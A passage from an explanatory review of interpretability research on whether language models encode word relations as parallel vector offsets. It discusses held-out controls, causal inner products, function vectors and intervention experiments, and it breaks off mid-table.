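2. For each layer and each direction, record the coordinates of the question word (q), the separator that follows it (s) and the answer (a) in all 1,000 examples.
3. Fit the equation a = αq + βs + γ and measure R², the share of the variation in a that the equation explains.

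The 30 directions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation in the hidden states. The average of the three best R² values ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 across models and tasks, and was usually above 0.85. When Lee and Vijayan shuffled the answers, the average fell to 0.01 or 0.02. The fit was poor in early layers and improved in later ones.

They conclude that models can solve these tasks by simple vector algebra in a subspace. But the equation is looser than a parallelogram, which requires α to be 1 and the step to be the same in every direction. In the equation, each direction has its own α, β and γ. An α of −1 would reverse a coordinate, which is one reason antonyms can fit so well despite the proof that no offset expresses them. The method also never searches for the answer word.

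A high R² may not reflect the relation. The question word, separator and answer of an example are close together in the prompt, so any property that neighbouring tokens share, such as their position, would let two of them predict the third. Such properties are likely to appear in high-variance directions, given what Timkey and van Schijndel found about position. Shuffling the answers breaks this link as well as the correct pairing, so it doesn't show which one matters. In a second control, Lee and Vijayan replaced the answers with neutral tokens from the same prompt, such as line breaks, and R² was again close to zero, but this also changes the type of token. Shuffling answers only among examples at the same place in different prompts would separate position from pairing. Synonyms and antonyms also fit equally well in GPT-NeoX, with an R² of 0.97 each, which is suspicious because Lee and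 Vijayan say that the best directions for antonyms encode the concept "antonym".

Unlike most studies, this study also altered the hidden states. In four of the models, it doubled the last separator's coordinates on the three best directions in five layers. This changed the answer in at least 70% of trials for eleven of the twelve combinations of model and task. Changes of equal size on the three worst directions changed the answer in 25% of trials or fewer. The best directions therefore affect the output, but a changed answer doesn't show that the model computes the right answer by the fitted equation.

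### Models from 2025 and 2026

The newer studies here each measure something related, but none repeats Feucht and colleagues' word test on a model more recent than Llama-2-7b, the 2023 model that is the only one their code covers.

Liu and colleagues examined the hidden states of four of the models whose analogies they collected: DeepSeek-V3.1, two sizes of Qwen3, and Gemma-3-27B. In every fourth layer, they measured the cosine between the two offsets in an analogy and tested how well it predicted people's ratings of that analogy. The standardised regression coefficient was 0.094 for Gemma and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three, compared with 0.193 for GloVe vectors. The hidden-state coefficients were even lower when the words appeared inside the full analogy instead of alone. They conclude there is little evidence that the models represent analogies internally as parallelograms.

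The result is evidence against the idea that larger models have cleaner word geometry, at least in their raw hidden states. But Feucht and colleagues also got their poor scores from raw hidden states. The coefficients combine all the sampled layers, which could hide a few good ones. And predicting ratings is a different task from finding *Beijing*, because the search may fail to retrieve the answer to an analogy that people rate highly.

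Sentences, by contrast, can form almost perfect parallelograms. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using the hidden state of the full stop in language models including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The paper cites Linzen's criticism and keeps the question items in the candidate pool. In ModernBERT, a sentence-embedding model, the offsets between matching pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.89, far above the 0.5 needed for the correct answer to beat b.

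These offsets are much easier to match than word offsets because both pairs swap the same word for the same other word. The result shows that a sentence's vector is roughly a sum of contributions from its subject, verb and object. It doesn't test whether a relation such as "capital of" has the same offset for different countries. A formula that adds contributions in this way explained more than 90% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors, but the researchers claim only more than 60% for the three language models.

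Spelling interferes even in the input table. *ICA Lens* (2026) splits the token embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B into statistically independent components. *King* and *queen* share a component for royalty, but *queen* also has strong components for "female" and the letter Q, while the main components of *king* include one for the letter K and none for "male". So the offset from *king* to *queen* includes a change of initial letter, which the offset from *man* to *woman* doesn't share. Inflections work better, as they did in Word2Vec. *Vocab Diet*, by Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, reports that adding a fixed offset to a base form such as *walk* can produce many of its variants, such as *walked* or *Walk*, in both the input and output tables of large language models.

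### Is it fair to choose a subspace?

It is reasonable to project hidden states onto a subspace before testing whether offsets are parallel. A hidden state has to hold everything the model may need for its next prediction, including spelling, position and grammar, so the test shouldn't require the country-to-capital offset to dominate all of this. But with thousands of dimensions and a few dozen word pairs, some projection will make almost any set of offsets look parallel, so the value of the test depends on how the researcher found the subspace.

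The concept lens does well by this standard. Feucht and colleagues chose the heads, and the number 80, using a copying task that contains no capitals or family relations, so the lens was not fitted to the analogies. A researcher can still choose between two lenses for each task, and reporting the better one raises the score a little by luck, but the results on meaning and spelling tasks are mostly what one would expect from the heads' names.

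A projection fitted to the word pairs, like the one from LDA, has to be tested on pairs that were not used to fit it, just as a fitted matrix does. Holding out only questions is not enough, because 30 pairs generate 870 questions, and every pair in a held-out question would also appear in the questions used for fitting.

Picking the best layer is a milder version of the same problem. It can't explain the rise from 47% to 80%, because the best layer was also picked for the raw hidden states. For the rank test, Feucht and colleagues chose the layer that did best "in the vanilla setting", which seems to mean without a lens. That choice would favour the lenses least. When a score has no comparison, choosing the layer on half the pairs and reporting accuracy on the other half would remove the bias, as would publishing the results for every layer.

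A projection that kept only the step between the two groups would also make the offsets of new pairs look parallel, so testing on held-out pairs can't show whether the subspace captures the pairing. As with pairing consistency, the control is to fit the same kind of projection to shuffled pairs and compare the two projections on held-out words.

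## How can a direction be tested without nearest-neighbour search?

Holding out word pairs also lets researchers test for a shared direction without any search. They estimate the direction from some of the pairs, usually by averaging their offsets, and check whether the offsets of the remaining pairs point the same way. For example, they could estimate the direction from *man* : *woman* and *actor* : *actress*, then measure how far the offset from *king* to *queen* extends in that direction, which is its projection. They compare this projection with those of pairs that don't have the relation, such as random pairs of words or mismatched words from the related pairs.

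In this test, other words can't outrank *queen*, and closeness to *king* doesn't favour *queen*, so the size of the vocabulary and the rule about question words no longer matter.

### Why the tested pair must be left out

A fitted plane can be as weak a piece of evidence as a fitted matrix or projection. Suppose 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-2-7b, are each labelled "male" or "female" by tossing a coin. If the points are in general position (no point lies in the flat space through the others), some plane separates the two labels perfectly, however the coins land. This is possible because a plane has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one for each dimension and a constant, while the points impose only 100 conditions. Perfect separation of the points used for fitting is therefore no evidence of a gender direction.

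Averaging has a similar problem. The average of N unrelated unit offsets has a cosine of about 1/√N with each of them, which is 0.45 for five pairs and the 0.14 given earlier for 50. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so even 0.14 would look like overwhelming evidence of a shared direction. Leaving the tested pair out of the average brings the cosine back to about zero.

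The safe rule is to leave out the tested pair and every other pair that shares a word with it. Suppose the list contains both *crow* : *black* and *coal* : *black*. If the three word vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the two offsets have a cosine of 0.5 simply because both contain *black*.

### The test in a model's output table

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) applied this kind of test to language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ in only one concept, such as *king* and *queen* for male ⇒ female. They define a concept as having a linear representation in the output table if the offset of every such pair is a positive multiple of one vector. The offsets can differ in length, so the definition allows both parallelograms and the trapezoids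 that Ri and colleagues described.

In the output table, an offset has a definite role in the model's predictions. With h as the last hidden state,

log [p(queen) / p(king)] = h · (queen − king)

If *queen* − *king* and *woman* − *man* are parallel, moving h along any line raises or lowers both log-odds together.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7b, most of them from BATS and the rest, such as English ⇒ French, from elsewhere. For each word pair, they averaged the offsets of all the other pairs in the concept, scaled the average to unit length and projected the left-out offset onto it. They compared these projections with those of the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs were clearly more aligned with the direction than the random ones. These included country ⇒ capital, thing ⇒ colour and small ⇒ big, a list of opposites always given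 in the same order. The exception was thing ⇒ part, with pairs such as *bus* : *seats*.

The evidence is uneven because Park and colleagues could use only words that Llama-2 stores as one token. This left 63 pairs for noun plurals, 15 for capitals and four for pronouns and their possessives. They published the results as histograms without a significance test, so those from the small lists are hard to judge.

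They also tested the directions on ordinary text. The French ⇒ Spanish direction, estimated only from word pairs, separated the last hidden states of random French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male ⇒ female direction did not. The separation is more persuasive than a result on another set of word pairs would have been, because the passages aren't translations of each other and weren't used in the estimate.

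### Shuffling the pairs hardly changes the projections

Random pairs are a weak control for a relation like "capital of". Shuffling the partners leaves the average offset the same, as it does for the averaged offsets that Drozd and colleagues used, so correct and shuffled pairs have exactly the same average projection onto any fixed direction v. If v is instead computed with one pair left out at a time, the averages can differ slightly, because v then varies slightly from pair to pair.

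In the invented space of countries and capitals, the capital-of direction would easily pass this test, although nothing in the space connects *France* to *Paris*. With 15 arbitrary pairs and a distance of 1 between the groups, each left-out offset has a projection of 1/√(1 + 2/14), or 0.94, onto the average of the others, while the projections of unrelated word pairs average zero.

Park and colleagues' result for capitals is therefore good evidence that capitals lie further than countries along some direction, but not that the model matches each country to its capital. Their one failure, on things and their parts, fits this reading, because parts may not form an obvious group the way colour names do. For concepts such as French versus Spanish, separating the groups is most of what matters.

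A test of the pairing must use a quantity that depends on which capital is matched with which country, such as the spread of the projections. If countries that lie unusually far along v have capitals that do too, these deviations cancel in the differences for correct pairs but not for shuffled ones, so the projections of correct pairs vary less. The cosines used to measure pairing consistency also depend on the matching.

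### Classifying offsets by relation

Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, ran into this problem with static embeddings. They collected 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations and trained a linear classifier to tell nine of the relations apart from the offsets alone. With Word2Vec vectors, it reached an average F-score of 0.97 on held-out pairs. (The F-score combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, with recall, roughly the share of correct pairs accepted.)

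Assigning word pairs to relations was much easier because every pair belonged to one of the nine relations. Vylomova and colleagues then trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each relation and added an equal number of random pairs to the test set. Precision fell sharply for several relations. The past-tense classifier accepted *turn* : *took*, which pairs a verb with the past tense of a different verb. They concluded that the classifiers had learned syntax without learning which words belong together.

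Their remedy was to train the classifiers on two kinds of negative example, reversed pairs (*took* : *take*) and pairs whose second word came from another pair in the same relation. Each cell gives precision and then recall:

| Relation | Example | Without negative examples | With negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole to part | airplane : cockpit | 0.13 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| Object and action | zip : coat | 0.44 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
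| Collective noun | army : ants | 0.43 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.41 |
| Verb to third person | accept : accepts | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Present to past tense | know : knew | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.84 |
| Prefix *re-* | vote : revote | 1.00 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.13 |

The improvement is large for some relations, but it isn't evidence of a single direction. Shuffling leaves the average projection unchanged, so a linear classifier can't give correct pairs a higher average score than shuffled ones. Vylomova and colleagues used classifiers with curved boundaries, which don't have this limit.

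They also checked for lexical memorisation. If the training data contains *animal* : *cat*, *animal* : *dog* and *animal* : *pig*, a classifier can learn to accept any pair that starts with *animal*. When the training and test sets shared no words, the original classifiers' precision fell quickly as the number of random pairs grew. Classifiers trained with negative examples lost only a little precision, but their recall was much lower.

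### Why ordinary cosine may be the wrong measure

The projection test needs a way to measure angles, and a language model's predictions don't determine which one to use. For example, the offsets (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the output table have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate of every row by 10 and dividing the second coordinate of every last hidden state by 10 leaves all the dot products, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged. But the offsets become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine falls to 0.10.

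Exactly parallel offsets would stay parallel under a linear change of coordinates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. But real offsets are only roughly parallel, so their measured alignment depends on the coordinates.

Park and colleagues therefore looked for a measure based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. Language and gender are separable, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which separable concepts are at right angles. To find one, they assumed that knowing one concept's value for a random word in the vocabulary reveals little about a separable concept. The result is

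⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the output table, which records how much the rows vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Directions along which the whole vocabulary varies a lot count for less. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 also multiplies its variance by 100, so the two effects cancel and the cosine in the example stays the same. The assumptions still allow many such measures, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing this one over the others.

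In Llama-2, the ordinary dot product did surprisingly well, since most separable concepts were nearly at right angles under it as well as under the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product reflected meaning but the ordinary dot product didn't. This is a reason to report both measures, particularly for models like Gemma that use the same embedding table for input and output.

Near-right angles are weak evidence that the causal inner product is correct, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that this orthogonality occurs almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues cite similar findings, including that the rescaling can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular. The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact*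 (2026), which takes near-zero values of this product as a sign that concepts in different languages are separable. This problem affects the left-out projections less, because Park and colleagues compared them with random pairs.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a high cosine between a linear probe and an average offset may depend on the coordinates. Averaging offsets requires no measure of angle, but comparing them by cosine does. Offsets and probe weights also respond differently to a change of coordinates. If the second coordinate of every hidden state is multiplied by ten, so is that of every offset, but the probe's second weight must be divided by ten to give the same reading.

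### Why training might align the offsets

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a theory for models that predict the next token. In their simplified model, each token is a list of yes-or-no concepts, and the context determines some of them but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender.

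Jiang and colleagues' first argument resembles the one for GloVe. Suppose the odds of female against male are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then h · (*queen* − *king*) equals h · (*woman* − *man*) for the hidden state h of each such context, so the two offsets agree in the part of the space that these hidden states span. They call the equal-odds condition stringent. A sentence about a nurse and one about a plumber, for example, can both leave gender open but suggest different odds.

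The other argument, which doesn't require equal odds, starts from contexts that settle gender, where the model has to push the probability of the wrong word towards zero. After a context that requires a female word, training moves both *queen* − *king* and *woman* − *man* towards that context's hidden state. After a context that requires a male word, it moves both offsets away from that context's hidden state. In a simplified version of this problem with fixed hidden states, Jiang and colleagues proved that gradient descent makes all the offsets for a concept parallel in the limit.

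In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, offsets for the same concept in the output table had average cosines of 0.97 to nearly 1. In Llama-2, offsets for the same concept were also more aligned than offsets for different concepts, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. The theory assumes that every token corresponds to exactly one combination of concepts, which isn't true of words like *bank*, so it explains why offsets tend to align but not the model's actual geometry. The theory also helps explain why ordinary cosine worked reasonably well in Llama-2, since gradient descent tends to put unrelated concepts at nearly right angles.

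### Concepts without clear word pairs

The offset from *king* to *queen* reflects more than gender. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the two words also differ in their rank in a pack of cards. Averaging the offsets over a list of word pairs doesn't remove such a difference if most of the pairs share it. If the female words in a list are mostly longer, as *actress* is, the average offset will partly encode length. Left-out pairs from the same list will pass the test for the same reason, so a second list without the length difference is a better check.

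Some concepts, such as truthfulness, have no suitable word pairs. Nguyen and Leng instead take the differences between hidden states for contrasting prompts, scale each difference to unit length and add them up, so that one very long difference can't dominate the sum. They report that these directions work well for monitoring and steering Llama models.

Other concepts have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the definition to concepts such as "is an animal" and estimates vectors for more than 900 of them in Gemma and Llama-3. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) combines directions with thresholds, so that *bird* is the region where "has feathers", "lays eggs" and similar attributes are all high enough. Both extensions concern which words belong to a category,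 so they are less useful for a relation like "capital of", which depends on which words are paired.

### What a claim about a direction has to specify

Lee and colleagues argue in their survey that the claim "concepts are represented linearly" is too vague to be false, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the concepts they meant. They propose that each claim specify a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Under their definition, a feature is linearly represented if some linear map can recover it from the vectors at that location with average error on the dataset below a stated tolerance.

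Whether a test finds a linear direction can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99%. A researcher who tried only the colours might have concluded that the model didn't represent the board linearly.

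Where in the model a direction is tested matters as much. Park and colleagues' capital result applies to 15 pairs of single-token names in the output table of Llama-2-7b. It doesn't transfer to the middle layers. Lee and colleagues say experiments usually find the clearest linear structure there, although the theories cover only the last layer, and they list this mismatch as an open problem.

The proposed definition is weaker than requiring a parallelogram, because a linear map can read a feature even when no two offsets are parallel. It also needs either a dataset with many more words than dimensions or a held-out dataset. With only 100 words in 4,096 dimensions and no held-out data, a linear map could fit any labelling, so every labelling would count as linearly represented.

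Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a model forming a representation and using it. Left-out projections and probes on hidden states are evidence that the model has formed one, since they show what a researcher can read from the vectors. Evidence that the model uses the representation requires intervening on the model as it runs.

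## Does the model use the offsets when it answers?

A model's hidden states can contain a perfectly regular direction that has no effect on its answers. Suppose the last hidden state has two coordinates, and every capital's vector equals its country's vector plus (0, 1), so the parallelogram is exact. The model scores each word by the dot product of the hidden state with that word's row in the output table. If every row has a zero in its second coordinate, that coordinate never affects a score. A researcher would find the direction at once, but removing it would not change the model's answers.

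In the middle of a network, what matters is whether later layers respond to the direction. A researcher can usually test this in one of these ways:

- Insert a vector by adding it to a hidden state. If the output changes as predicted, the vector can produce the behaviour, though the model may normally get there by another route.
- Remove a vector or a component. If the answer disappears, the model depended on it. If the answer survives, another part of the network may have done the same job.
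- Swap a vector from one run into another. The inserted vector is then one that the model itself produced, so the swap is less likely to push the network into a state it never normally reaches.

### A vector that turns countries into capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for vector addition that the model performs itself. They studied six models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). Each prompt gave one worked example before the question. For example, a prompt gave the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. The other main tasks were to capitalise the first letter of a colour word (*brown* to *Brown*) and to put a verb into the past tense.

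Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately and also adds its output to the hidden state. Because the hidden state is a running total, a researcher can multiply it at any layer by the output table to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. For the Poland question, the top word in GPT-2 Medium is *Poland* in layers 15 to 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 on. Averaged over the questions each model answered correctly, the input word also appeared in earlier layers than the answer in most of the models, and this pattern was clearer in the larger ones.

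At layer 19, the feed-forward network adds a vector to a hidden state that stands for *Poland*, and the result stands for *Warsaw*. To find out whether this vector works for other countries, Merullo and colleagues did the following:

1. Save the feed-forward output, o, from a single prompt about Poland.
2. Write a new prompt that gives no hint of capitals. It repeats three random words and a country (*table mug free China table mug free China*) and stops just before the country is due again, so that the model is about to produce *China*.
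3. Replace the feed-forward outputs in the last five or six of the 24 layers with o.
4. Check how highly the model now ranks *Beijing*.

| Task | Right answer ranked first | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitalising | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The right answer also moved up when it didn't reach the top. On an average that gives high ranks the most weight, the correct capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place for countries and from 17th to 4th for US states, which were not used to derive the vector. Irregular verbs (6th to 3rd) improved about as much as regular ones (7th to 3rd), so the past-tense vector does more than attach *-ed*.

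Reversing the capitalising vector also reverses its effect, as expected of a direction. When Merullo and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks in the top third of GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on the capitalising task was 4.5%, compared with 41% for the intact model. Replacing the networks with the vector raised accuracy to 29.5%, while replacing them with its negative lowered it to zero.

This is better evidence that the model uses the offsets than any parallelogram score, because one of the model's own layers produced the vector and the test measures the model's own output. But the success rates are modest, and the intervention took more than one additive step. Replacing one layer's output with the vector moved the right answer up the ranking but not to the top, so the researchers replaced the outputs of several layers with the same vector. They think the model normally makes several similar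 updates in a row.

### How much of the answer the vector supplies

If x is the hidden state before the addition and u is a word's row in the output table, then, ignoring the final normalisation, the word's new score is

(x + o) · u = x · u + o · u

One vector o serves every country, so it cannot contain anything specific to China. If it adds about the same amount to every capital, the ranking among capitals stays exactly as it was in x. Some invented scores show what follows:

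| Country | Word | Score before | Added by o | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | *China* | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| | *Beijing* | 7 | +5 | 12 |
| | *Vienna* | 3 | +5 | 8 |
| Armenia | *Armenia* | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| | *Yerevan* | 3 | +5 | 8 |
| | *Vienna* | 4 | +5 | 9 |

The vector moves the output from countries to capitals, and the hidden state for the country determines which capital ranks first. The errors are consistent with this. When the intervention failed, the top word was usually still the country but sometimes another city, such as *Vienna* for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associates some less-mentioned countries with their capitals. For many countries the association must be strong, since the right capital already ranked about 10th in the whole vocabulary before the intervention.

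Adding a country-to-capital offset o to the model's state for *China* can produce *Beijing* even if the offsets from countries to capitals are far from parallel. It succeeds whenever the state for *China* already gives *Beijing* a higher score than other capitals and o lifts capitals above all other words. Even in an exact parallelogram, where Beijing = China + o, everything that distinguishes *Beijing* from *Paris* is already in the vector for *China*. A successful insertion is therefore good evidence that the model uses a step from one group of words to another, but weak evidence that it relies on equal offsets between individual words. Ranking only the capitals, before and after the insertion, would show whether o helps match countries to their capitals.

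### Where the additive step is missing

The feed-forward step seems to matter when the model has to recall something that isn't in the prompt. In the colour task, if the worked example's answer is *silver* instead of *Silver*, the model only has to copy the next colour word unchanged. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 of BLOOM's feed-forward networks, which hold 39 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 17% on the copying version and by 73%, to 1%, on the version that needed a capital letter. In the capital-cities task, when the prompt contained the answer, GPT-2 Medium reached *Warsaw* without first passing through *Poland*.

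Six further tasks tested how far the pattern extends. Three involve relations in which several inputs can share an answer:

| Task | Example | Accuracy of GPT-2 Medium | Input word rises before the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to nationality | Balzac : French | 73.2% | No |
| Country to language | Argentina : Spanish | 71.2% | No |
| Animal to category | anaconda : snake | 30.4% | No |
| Noun plurals | album : albums | 51.6% | Only sometimes |
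| Third-person verbs | become : becomes | 22.4% | Yes |
| Adjectives with *un-* | able : unable | 12.0% | Yes |

The model was most accurate on two relations that showed no sign of the step, so it must have another way of answering them. This matches the failure of exact offsets on many-to-one relations, but the evidence is indirect because, for these tasks, the researchers looked for the characteristic sequence of top words and did not try inserting a vector. They conclude that the mechanism is specific to one-to-one relations, but the mixed result for plurals suggests that being one-to-one isn't enough.

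Most of the evidence about capital cities also comes from one small model, GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-J, the same procedure worked very well for capitalising words, less well for the past tense, and barely at all for capital cities. The layers to replace had to be chosen by hand for GPT-2 Medium, so GPT-J may use a similar step that the procedure missed. The capitalising vector also works less well on words that are a single token in lower case but several when capitalised. For example, GPT-2 has one token for *purple* but splits *Purple* into *Pur* and *ple*.

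### A theory of the additive step

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, asked why training would produce this arithmetic. In their model, each task has two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Vector a represents what the task's answers have in common, such as being a capital, and vector b distinguishes its two possible answers. An input word is 0.1a + b or 0.1a − b, and the matching answer is a + b or a − b, respectively.

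Adding a to the input word 0.1a + b gives 1.1a + b, which has a cosine of 0.999 with the right answer and 0.05 with the wrong one, so the addition solves the task if the network can work out from the prompt which a to add. Bu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with one attention layer learns to do this by gradient descent on question-and-answer sentences. Its error on new prompts can then become arbitrarily small. When the network trains only on lists of word pairs, the attention output also picks up parts of b, which interfere with the addition. In a simulation of this case, the test error stayed at 0.2.

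The proof explains how a network could learn to retrieve the shared vector. It doesn't explain why a country is paired with its capital, because the assumptions already give both the same b. Bu and colleagues also plot hidden states from GPT-2 Medium in which the input word plus the task vector lands near the answer, but the plots have only two or three dimensions, where offsets easily look more parallel than they are. The paper limits its theory to some kinds of factual recall with single-token answers.

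### Function vectors

Some vectors make a model carry out a task without being offsets between words. Todd and colleagues found them in attention heads while studying in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from example pairs in the prompt. They worked with GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2. Their procedure for a task such as antonyms was:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct example pairs, and average each head's output at the last token.
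2. Run it on prompts whose example answers are shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. In these runs, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and over many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, they kept 10 out of 448.
5. Add up those heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the task's function vector.

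They then added the vector to the last token's hidden state, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, without and then with the vector:

| Model | Shuffled examples in the prompt | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% / 90.8% | 5.5% / 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% / 90.7% | 6.7% / 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% / 96.5% | 8.2% / 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when it saw ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. On 34 other tasks, with no examples in the prompt, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 (70B). The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a word in place of x, GPT-J gave the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector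 and 67.7% of the time with it.

Todd and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that function vectors trigger a computation instead of acting as word offsets. The simplest is that the antonym vector makes the model take *big* to *small* and *small* to *big*, which provably no single offset can do.

They also tested whether a function vector works by making a set of words more likely. Multiplied by the output table, the capital vector gives *Moscow*, *Bangkok*, *Paris*, *London* and *Madrid* as its top words, and the past-tense vector gives past-tense verbs. The researchers built new vectors that give the same probabilities, either for the top 100 words or for all 50,000 in the vocabulary, and used them in place of the originals on prompts with no examples:

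| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Capitalising | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

For most tasks, a vector that only favours the right hundred words falls far short of the full effect. For capitals it recovers over two thirds, as one would expect if a large part of the task is to make capitals more likely as a group, while the country's own representation determines which one. The last column is harder to interpret. In principle, 50,000 probabilities determine a vector of a few thousand numbers almost completely, apart from its length. Where the rebuilt vector does much worse, the difference probably lies in directions that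 hardly affect the output scores but matter to the layers in between.

The last argument is that a function vector works in the early and middle layers, but its effect drops almost to zero in late ones. If it only shifted the output towards the answer, it should work just as well in late layers. Todd and colleagues point out that the vectors in the GPT-2 experiment look more like word offsets, because they have most of their effect in late layers and little or none in early ones. The drop in the function vector's effect rules out an offset that acts directly on the output scores, but the model could still use an offset between middle-layer representations, which later layers would then convert into a word.

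Function vectors can form parallelograms of their own. One task is to copy the first item in a list of countries, another is to copy the last item, and a third is to give the capital of the first. The sum

last-item copy + first-item capital − first-item copy

should be a vector for giving the capital of the last country. In GPT-J, this sum produced the right capital 60% of the time, while the function vector extracted directly for the task managed 15% and the model itself, with ten examples in the prompt, 32%. For the antonym of the last word the sum scored only 7%, and for its French translation 6%, against 25% and 45% for the model with examples. This is the parallelogram test without its usual weakness, because the model's answer decides whether the sum works, and no nearby word can win by being similar to one of the terms. But the corners of the parallelogram are tasks, so the successes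 say nothing about offsets between words.

### Concepts that a model encodes but barely uses

A function vector reflects the format of a question as well as the relation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, showed this in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They posed antonym and category questions in English, in another language and as multiple choice. The function vectors for multiple-choice antonym questions were more similar to those for multiple-choice category questions than to those for ordinary antonym questions.

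To find a purer representation, the researchers tested whether each head's outputs were more similar for pairs of prompts that shared a concept. They summed the outputs of the three heads that did best into a concept vector. For antonyms and categories, these vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Some of this similarity comes from choosing heads that group prompts by concept. Inserting the vectors and measuring their effect is a more informative test.

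With no examples in the prompt, concept vectors did little:

| Model | Accuracy with function vectors | Accuracy with concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 2% |

Part of the gap may arise because the concept vector sums only three heads, while the function vector for the larger model sums 100. But many heads that encoded the concept well also had little effect when the researchers swapped their outputs one at a time. The concept vector was sometimes correct even when the model's answer was wrong. A real model can therefore contain a regular structure that contributes little to its next word.

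Concept vectors did affect the answer when the prompt was ambiguous. Opiełka and colleagues mixed antonym and translation examples, so that the answer to *export* could be either its opposite or its French translation, and added the concept vector at ten times its normal size. Antonym answers became more likely, and a vector taken from French antonym prompts worked as well as one from English prompts. Function vectors lost more of their effect than concept vectors did when they came from French prompts. Both kinds of vector had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice prompts.

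Opiełka and colleagues found no shared vector for "next" and "previous". The best attention head scored 0.16 on a measure of how well a head groups prompts by concept, compared with 0.75 for concepts such as antonyms. But the 70-billion-parameter model was 98% accurate at naming the next or previous item in familiar lists such as weekdays, numbers and letters. On letter puzzles, where the model had to apply "next" to a given alphabet, accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% after a small reshuffle and zero after a larger one. They take this to mean that the model has memorised particular lists and lacks a general concept of "next". They acknowledge that they tested only one family of models and that their method detects only linear representations, so it could miss something like the circular representation of weekdays that others have found in language models.

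### Good analogies without parallelograms inside

A model may produce better analogies for reasons other than more regular word vectors. Liu and colleagues gave each of six models 40 attempts at each of 846 analogies and compared the answers with people's earlier answers to the same questions. Eight to ten online participants rated each of 4,048 completed analogies from 1 to 7 for how similar its two relations were.

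The models' answers were rated higher on average in five cases out of six. For comparison, the third column repeats how well parallelogram fit in each open model's hidden states predicted the ratings (the coefficient for GloVe was 0.193):

| Model | Average rating minus people's | Coefficient in the model's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +0.18 | not tested (closed model) |
| o4-mini | +0.17 | not tested (closed model) |
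| Qwen3-235B | +0.15 | 0.033 |
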